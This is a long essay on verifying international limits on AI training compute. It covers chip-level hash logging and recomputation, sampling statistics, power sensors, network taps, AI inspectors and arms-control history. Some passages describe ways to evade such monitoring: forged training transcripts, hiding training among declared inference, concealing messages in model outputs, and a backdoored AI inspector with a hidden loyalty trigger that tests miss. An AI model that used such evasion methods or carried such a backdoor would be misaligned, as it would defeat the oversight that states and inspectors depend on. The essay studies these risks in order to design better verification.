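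Inspectors would then pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the state owns. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for physical tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. The operator would have to match every hash to a transcript, and inspectors would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

Finally, the operator would load the transcript into a small cluster that both sides trusted, with no connection to the outside. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, the cluster would repeat the training steps up to the next copy. The segment would pass if

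difference between recorded and recomputed weights < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for rounding. The cluster could also add up the operations in the run and test the finished model, and it would report only whether the run had broken the rule.

Shavit's proposal was an outline that left several problems unsolved, and forgery is probably the hardest. The operator knows the true transcript, and a state might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on constructing a false one. Researchers had already broken the original checks, which were designed to prove ownership and faced a weaker opponent. An operator could also report a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, though inspectors could prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights generated by a known formula. Requiring operators to commit to the data before training begins would also make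 forgery harder, but that doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts at tasks can become its training data.

The scheme's guarantee wouldn't cover every chip. Chips that run climate models or other scientific work have no AI weights to record, and Shavit expected some chips to stay outside the scheme until somebody found a reliable way to tell such jobs from training.

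### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large training run leaves traces on thousands of them. If a state has misused *d* of its *N* chips, a chip picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − *d*/*N*. The chance that *n* random picks include at least one misused chip is

P = 1 − (1 − *d*/*N*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips have done forbidden work, examining 100 chips at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. Examining 230 gives a 90% chance, and examining 460 gives 99%. A 90% chance requires examining roughly 2.3 × *N*/*d* chips, where *N* is the total number of chips and *d* is the number misused, so the effort depends on the share of chips that the state has misused.

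Baker (2023) applied this to the whole world in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors might have to cover 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed then. Epoch AI's recent count is 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 90% chance of detection with each total.

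| Chips in the world | Chips misused | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 10,000 | 580,000 |
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 100,000 | 58,000 |
| 20.2 million (present day) | 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 20.2 million (present day) | 100,000 | 460 |

Counting H100-equivalents instead of physical chips makes little difference, because it changes *d* and *N* by about the same proportion. By Baker's rough estimate, even 580,000 checks a year would be only about four times the number of items that nuclear inspectors examine.

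Catching a training run before it finishes would take many more checks. A run to 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, so a yearly round of 460 checks would usually find it long after the model was finished. Weekly rounds would take about 24,000 checks a year. Shavit assumed that each chip would record a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, half the misused chips would hold no evidence after a week, so inspectors would need either more frequent snapshots or twice as many checks. Shavit thought one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so even 48,000 checks would need fewer than 50 inspectors.

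A stricter limit would take many more checks to enforce. With 1,000 chips, a cheat could reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft, in 29 days. Each monthly round would then take 46,500 checks. That is about 560,000 checks a year, which would require 560 inspectors, twice as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had in 2021.

These figures assume that every check works and that inspectors are equally likely to pick any chip. If inspectors instead visited 10 of 200 data centres at random, and the cheat had put the whole run in a single centre, they would have a 5% chance of visiting it, however many chips they examined at each site.

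Random sampling is also weak against a forged transcript. Suppose the operator divides the transcript into 1,000 segments and needs to fake only one, where the weights jump from a permitted run to the forbidden one. Inspectors who recompute 20 random segments have a 2% chance of picking the fake, and they would have to recompute 900 for a 90% chance. They need tests that identify suspicious segments, but researchers have found ways to defeat the ones proposed so far. Shavit suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger could never be sure of passing.

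### Better ways to repeat the work

Two runs of the same calculation on AI chips can differ slightly, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round as they go. Shavit's allowance for these differences also makes some cheating possible, such as hiding messages in a model's outputs or slipping unreported work in among the declared requests. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that inspectors may not need the allowance for inference. If the operator records the right details and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies, inspectors can reproduce the results to the last bit, even on a different kind of Nvidia chip.

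Training is harder to reproduce. *OVIG* (2026) still allows some mismatch, but sets the limit using experiments with harmless numerical differences. It compares gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the amount of recomputation. The provider hashes the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers, the customer later picks any block and range of steps, and a protected area of a processor recomputes only that piece. Both methods are for customers checking a company they have hired. A rival government would have more to gain from cheating and could also tamper with the hardware.

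Cryptography may eventually make some of this recomputation unnecessary. Shavit ruled out zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, because they were too inefficient for large training runs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. A summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* also says that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Such proofs would let an auditor check whether a company was still using the model that outsiders had tested, but they wouldn't show what the other chips in the data centre were doing.

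Some researchers want to start with inference because it is easier to check than training. Under inference-only verification, monitored chips could run approved models but not train new ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on this alone. Inference-only verification could support a complete pause in training. An agreement that allowed some training, like the one in the opening example, would need the harder checks on training.

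### Six layers

Inspectors also need to know whether the chips did anything besides the declared work. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own once fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | What inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Basic versions exist, but probably none that could withstand a state | The chip's designer and maker, and the secrecy of its signing key |
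| Network taps | Devices log samples of the data passing between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new networking hardware | The taps, and the operator's decryption keys |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use or other physical signals, and trusted machines recompute samples of the work | Simple sensors may do, but the analysis needs research | The sensors, the trusted machines and estimates of what each job should need |
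| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start quickly | That somebody who knows will take the risk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start quickly | That staff can't all keep to a false story |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepts and hacking | Exists already | For other countries, the word of the agency |

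The layer built into chips relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed record that a chip makes of what it is or what it has done. Secure boot ensures that the chip starts only with approved system software. That software can sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced a particular model. Confidential Computing lets a chip run an agreed test on secret data and release only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

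A hostile state would be a much more severe test, since it would have unlimited physical access to its own chips. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could sign false records that looked genuine. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in similar security features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

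Separate devices avoid the worst of these problems, because the two sides can design them together, keep them simple and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash and timestamp all the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that also uses network taps and aims to remove the need for chips that both sides trust.

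Scher and Thiergart favour a blunter device that restricts how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. A limit of one megabyte a second would be plenty for text. But to train a single model across many such groups, the operator would normally have to exchange an adjustment for every weight between them. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange would take 23 days at that rate, and a training run normally needs thousands of exchanges. Compression and less frequent exchanges would make cheating easier, perhaps much easier, so inspectors would have to keep the limit under review.

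The most recent test results are for sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a classifier used the electric current supplied to a chip to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on families of models it hadn't seen before. If its mistakes were evenly spread, 1,000 chips running only inference would still set off about 30 false alarms in each round of readings.

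The same researchers tried a stricter check, which learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. This is harder to evade because hidden training has to resemble the declared work, not just avoid looking like training. But an operator could train a model while inspectors were recording the declared work for reference, and later training might then look normal. It could also run training alongside the declared inference, on spare capacity. For a whole facility, the model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a regular rhythm in the power supply that training produces but ordinary inference doesn't.

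Inspectors could also use sensors for compute accounting. They would estimate how much computing the chips had done, then subtract the declared work that had passed their checks to find the unexplained remainder. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an error of 10% could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 290 days. With an error of 1%, hiding that many operations would take eight years. Greater precision might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

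Checks on personnel need the least new technology, and they make the technical layers harder to defeat. A hardware specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that secretly changing an existing chip's design would be difficult because several levels of staff normally have to approve changes. Large AI projects also involve many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train engineering AIs to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though somebody could remove that training.

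Most of the technical layers aren't ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on data centres within a few years, using purpose-built devices and a data centre that both sides had verified. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A more ambitious idea is to require cryptographic approval from several parties before chips can start a large run, which would automate the job of the two inspectors in the MIRI draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of this, and nobody has settled what should happen when one party doesn't respond.

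If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) by David (in Somerville). David doesn't claim to be an expert, but this assessment fits the other estimates. Working verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

### AI inspectors

Baker and colleagues compare fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors as ways to examine these records. A fixed test finds only what its programmers foresaw. Human auditors can follow up on anything odd, but they remember the secrets they see. An AI auditor could devise new tests as it worked, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards.

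Speed is another reason to use AI. Weekly visits would offer little protection against a run that could break the MIRI draft's limit within hours. An AI system could read power logs, network records and the operator's code around the clock, and compare new satellite images with the declared building plans. If it found a discrepancy, it could request a recomputation within minutes. It could also search complicated code for disguised model weights, a job that might take human auditors weeks.

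Two rival states could share an AI inspector by testing the same model, recording a hash of its weights and running it in a cluster they guarded together. A system like FlashProve could then prove that each report came from that model. The states could also limit the inspector's output, perhaps to a yes or no and the location of a suspicious record.

Trust is easier to establish in the software around the model. An article in Lawfare argues that both sides can inspect every byte of code and prove it correct for its purpose, which they can't do with a human inspector. Until recently such proofs were too laborious for most software. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs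 of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. For some libraries, Claude had first fixed bugs that it found.

This makes it realistic to expect proofs for much of the software that a monitoring system would need. Such proofs suit rivals particularly well. Chinese engineers wouldn't have to trust the American model that wrote a proof, because they could run it through their own copy of the checking program. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a related effort to prove low-level code for Nvidia chips correct, and recomputation would depend on such code.

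A proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Similar work might show that monitoring software never skips a log entry or sends out more data than the two sides agreed to. Such a proof wouldn't show that the sensors supplying the log are genuine, or that an AI model will interpret the log correctly.

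Nobody can yet give a comparable proof of a large model's judgement. A state that helped to train the inspector might give it a hidden loyalty, so that it reported violations accurately except when the records contained a particular pattern. Ordinary tests would probably miss this. If the inspector makes no mistakes in 3,000 random test cases, the two governments can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 0.1%, but they still won't know how it responds to a trigger that none of the tests contained.

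Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually expose a hidden loyalty. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also has the advantage of studying models it trained itself, whereas a government examining a shared inspector would have to allow for the possibility that its rival had trained the model to deceive those tools.

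Each government could instead build its own inspector, and both could treat an alarm from either one as grounds for a closer look. Suppose each inspector misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent records. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% of violations and flag about 2% of innocent records. If the Chinese inspector secretly ignores Chinese violations, the American one still catches 90% of them. Models trained in similar ways may miss the same violations, so two inspectors that both work as intended would probably miss between 1% and 10%.

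Whether there is one inspector or two, letting AI suggest where to look would be safer than letting it decide whether a state has cheated. Trusted machines can rerun the computation that triggered an alarm, whichever system raised it. When the AI reports nothing suspicious, there is no specific computation to rerun, so inspectors should still choose some chips at random. In the worldwide example, 460 random checks would still have a 90% chance of finding a run on 100,000 chips, even if the AI were steering everyone away from it.

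## Whether states can accept the inspection they would need

A government might accept that all these instruments work and still refuse to let a rival install them, for fear of what else the rival would learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. They used a model to work out how much inspection a deal needs and how much the states involved would tolerate.

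### How closely a rival must watch

In the model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period they bargain over something worth 1 in total, such as territory or influence. Under a deal, the watched state gets a bigger share in return for not arming, and loses it if its rival discovers any cheating. The deal can deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
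|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1, then 0.3 |
| τ | Chance that the rival detects a period of arming that hasn't yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | What the two states together gain from a deal, compared with having none | 2 |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.05 |
| W | What the watched state can expect once it has the new weapons | W − V = 4 |
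| V | What it can expect once its rival has punished it | W − V = 4 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from new weapons multiplied by the chance of getting them, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheating state risks losing. Its rival can offer at most S for compliance, because the rival would be better off with no deal than offering more. The cheating state loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, since everyone then finds out, or if it fails and the rival notices.

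When λ is 0.1, the condition becomes 0.19 + 1.71τ ≥ 0.33, so the rival needs about an 8% chance of detection in each period. When λ is 0.3, it becomes 0.57 + 1.33τ ≥ 1.09, and the rival needs about a 39% chance. If a state can arm three times as fast, its rival therefore needs almost five times the chance of detection. The numbers are invented, and the example keeps S and W − V fixed for illustration. In the full model both can change with λ, because the speed of arming affects what each state could expect without a deal. Coe and Vaynman also assume that periods are short and λ is small, so 0.3 is rather high.

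For AI, a large declared data centre has a high λ, since it could finish a forbidden run in about a month. The monitoring needed also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a skilled nuclear state to a hundred weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. By the same reasoning, MIRI's near-total ban would need closer monitoring than Daley's agreement, under which both states keep building AI and would gain less from a secret run.

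Mutual verification has to deter both states. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman consider a case where each side can arm and monitor the other, so the same S has to outweigh both states' temptations to arm. If λ is 0.1 for both and nothing else changes, each needs a 27% chance of detecting the other's arming, instead of 8%. In practice S would probably be larger because both would avoid the cost of arming, so the required chance of detection would be lower.

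### How much a state can afford to reveal

If satellites and spies already provide enough detection, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the watched state has to open up, and a second condition applies. Inspection must not teach the rival so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Let *x* be how much better the rival would do by attacking or arming with that information than it would do with no deal at all. Rearranged, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

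x ≤ S + k/δ − λ(W − V).

In the example, *x* can be at most 1.65 when λ is 0.1 and 0.85 when λ is 0.3. This simple version ignores that a leak would also change some values in the first condition. Faster arming therefore makes a deal harder to reach, because the rival needs to see more and the watched state can safely reveal less. If no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, the states will keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

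The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of the attempt at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and both would have saved the cost of arming until then.

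This corollary is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that engineers could remove the main obstacle by finding ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. But it assumes that a state could make detection certain by opening up enough. Coe and Vaynman also leave out false alarms, though they note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because an innocent state might be punished. An AI regime would probably miss some small hidden sites and flag many innocent ones, so inspection might not be enough even if it exposed no secrets.

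### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three cases, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed these inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes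 also guarded him. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved palaces, security facilities or similar sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to him.

This is a convincing explanation of the refusals. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. That is less certain, because Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after 1991, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and Washington wanted Saddam gone in any case.

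Iraq also shows how hard it is to interpret a refusal. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state that turned inspectors away from a data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might be protecting an intelligence agency that used the same machines. Shavit's scheme would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, which could be a serious mistake.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain sight, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military work, so limits on them would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, feared that inspectors would discover how low the country's stocks of war material were, which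 its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. China might similarly not want inspectors to see how far behind it was in AI, and an American company might not want investors to learn that its lead was small.

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and a senior American official later said that the inspections had been no more acceptable to the Americans. By the time the two governments signed SALT I in 1972, satellites could count missile launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited launchers and needed no inspectors. Proposals to limit compute make a similar compromise, since governments are worried about what the models can do. Coe and Vaynman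 credit satellites for the move from refusal to agreement, but the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain SALT I somewhat differently. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its military missiles. By the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on open pads. Better cameras would have helped much less if the two had still looked alike.

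Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies on two measures. The first was how easily an observer could distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection a deal needs. The second was how widely armed forces and businesses used the technology, which matters because inspectors looking at something used everywhere will also learn about much else.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
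|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on national intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom-right corner, the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

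How hard a technology is to verify can change over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually tell what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s, satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In one round, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one.

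Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict how they use AI than to limit its development. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which is little help against a catastrophe.

Inspection is more promising for large data centres than for AI in general. Daley places them between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Outsiders can find a very large data centre quite easily but can't see what it is computing. A limit on the size of training runs would apply whatever a run was for, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden runs from permitted ones, but not military work from civilian. This is technically difficult but doesn't require them to judge anyone's intentions.

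The wide range of uses for data centres would remain a problem, because the same building may serve online shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies. States could reduce this problem by moving all large training runs to dedicated sites. That would make AI more like nuclear technology, where states have accepted intrusive inspection partly because inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack. A dedicated AI site would still contain some of its owner's most valuable secrets, and it would be an obvious target.

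### Three inspections or seven

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival unsure whether the inspected state is complying. Critics in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

AI could speed up this loop, because software that detects forbidden training can also extract secrets from records that look harmless. Reports on chip use over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of faults might show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state must also consider what future AI could learn from records its rival has stored. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis increases both the chance of detection, τ, and the leak, *x*.

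Daley's main historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some suspicious sites. In 1960 it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the next year, complaining of "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had reduced its request to seven, and the Soviet Union was again willing to consider two or three.

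Neither number, seven inspections a year or three, came from a scientific calculation. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* had estimated that suspicious tremors might prompt as many as 100 requests for inspection a year. Suppose that ten of those 100 were secret tests and that inspectors picked sites at random. Seven visits would have a 53% chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have a 27% chance. A government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed among themselves about how many visits they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

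On 15 July 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Within two weeks, the three governments agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. An AI agreement could similarly cover the huge training runs that are easy to monitor and leave out smaller or more secret work.

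This history fits only part of Daley's loop. Soviet fear of spying restricted access and left doubt, but the Americans reduced their demand from 20 visits to seven. The loop is therefore more a plausible warning about AI than a pattern confirmed by the events of 1963. The role of critics is clearer. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of the treaty assumed conditions that made this easy. Critics of an AI treaty could point to hidden data centres, training runs spread across several countries and more efficient training. Some of these objections would be sound, and negotiators would need a way to tell which.

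Daley therefore wants experts from both sides to test monitoring systems together before governments settle their positions. He also proposes "filterability", which would let the inspected state check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose almost the opposite: the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. That would make it harder for the body to hide a violation, but it would also leak more information about the inspected state.

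How much doubt a government will tolerate can change with its politics. Vaynman (2026) argues in a book on arms control that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. So an American or Chinese government may accept inspections that its predecessor refused.

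### Checking without revealing secrets

In principle, a neutral inspector who reported only whether each side was complying would remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's infiltration of the weapons inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Privacy-preserving methods such as confidential computing replace the inspector with a program that both sides have approved. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the United States and China could use such methods to verify a treaty without revealing their secrets.

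Harack's main example is the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the trial was designed to test a model without the institute seeing the model or Anthropic seeing the test questions. Each side first published a fake version of its secret material, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real material. Both sides then read and approved the program. They sent the real material, encrypted, to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The enclave ran the test, released the result to the researcher and shut down.

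The trial was very small and used no real secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Everything ran on one H100. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could carry out such a procedure together, but it did not test the enclave against anyone trying to break in.

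Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used real secrets in *Double Blind Evals*. They ran Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions that no model had seen before, again on a single H100. This was a big step forward for commercial testing, but it would reassure a rival state less, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the record of what software was running. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. Even without these shortcuts, the method protects secrets only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together to steal them. China would have little reason to rely on that if both companies were American.

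Harack thinks developers could use the 2024 trial's approach at scale today for commercial models. That may be too optimistic for the largest models, which need many chips working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal secrets about the model, and left that problem to future research. Harack is much more cautious about state secrets, because current enclaves were not built to withstand a great power. He suggests that both states guard a neutral data centre and check records there against earlier hashes, much as in Shavit's scheme.

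Even then, a program could check only the records a state brought to it. To look for undeclared data centres, inspectors would have to visit suspicious buildings, some of which would be military bases or weapons factories. In the earlier example with 10,000 innocent industrial sites, they would have to look into between 140 and 1,850 places, far more than the seven inspections Khrushchev refused to accept.

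## What the arms-control record shows about cheating and breakout

Khrushchev refused inspectors in 1963, but many governments have since admitted them, and others have signed treaties that a rival could check only from a distance. Several of these governments cheated. How reassuring the record is depends on what exposed each violation and how far it had gone by then.

### A ban without inspectors

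The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) found that the Soviet Union was already violating the main provisions of the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed. Its leaders had recently decided to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. They classified the programme even more highly than their nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The programme involved five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that took part under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

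Western governments had one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. By then it had been running in breach of the convention for 17 years.

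Soviet officials continued to deceive others about their biological weapons programme after the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet documents from the months that followed. One senior official sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme, and in August the foreign minister was still denying to his American counterpart that the country had biological weapons. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. A leader's assurance is weak evidence even when he believes it, because his officials may have lied to him.

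The case also suggests that informants are less likely to come forward than one might hope. In the earlier example, 200 people who each had a 1% chance of exposing a hidden AI project gave an 87% chance that at least one would. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens in the civilian part of the Soviet programme at between 1,000 and 2,000. If 1,000 of them worked there throughout, it took 17,000 person-years to produce the first defector. At that rate, the chance that someone would expose a one-year AI project with 200 staff is only

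200 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 1.2%.

One defection is very little evidence for estimating a rate, and Soviet scientists could seldom travel. But a government hiding its most important AI project could also restrict travel.

The origins of the Soviet biological weapons programme show that a state's restraint may not reassure a rival that can't check it. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and reporters watched as the United States destroyed its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured some of the former weapons buildings and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still developing such weapons. Zilinskas thinks that some in the Soviet military probably came to believe that the work had moved to companies and universities.

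Some Soviet officials also had reasons to exaggerate the threat. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who did most to persuade the leadership to back the new programme, reportedly said that the party wouldn't fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. If American companies paused AI training and invited journalists to see the idle machines, officials in Beijing might be just as sceptical, and some Chinese laboratories would gain from encouraging their doubts.

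### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a large gap until the 1990s. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material that these members declare. According to Baker, inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they should notice a theft before anyone could turn the material into a bomb.

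Iraq accepted these inspections but also built facilities that it didn't declare. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad where inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel. The agency could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it rarely did because governments expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Baker reports that the negotiators who designed the system around 1970 had probably expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants.

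The agencies missed most of it, and it came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the 1991 war and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent about a decade trying to enrich uranium, partly by an electromagnetic method that the United States had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned. Iraq had not yet made enough for a bomb, though Baker judges that it came close. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under inspection, but it dropped the plan when bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

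This near miss persuaded governments to strengthen the system. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The state must then also report its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, which can reveal enrichment because it scatters distinctive particles of uranium. A centrifuge workshop missing from the state's list is now suspicious in itself, much like the unauthorised mine in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

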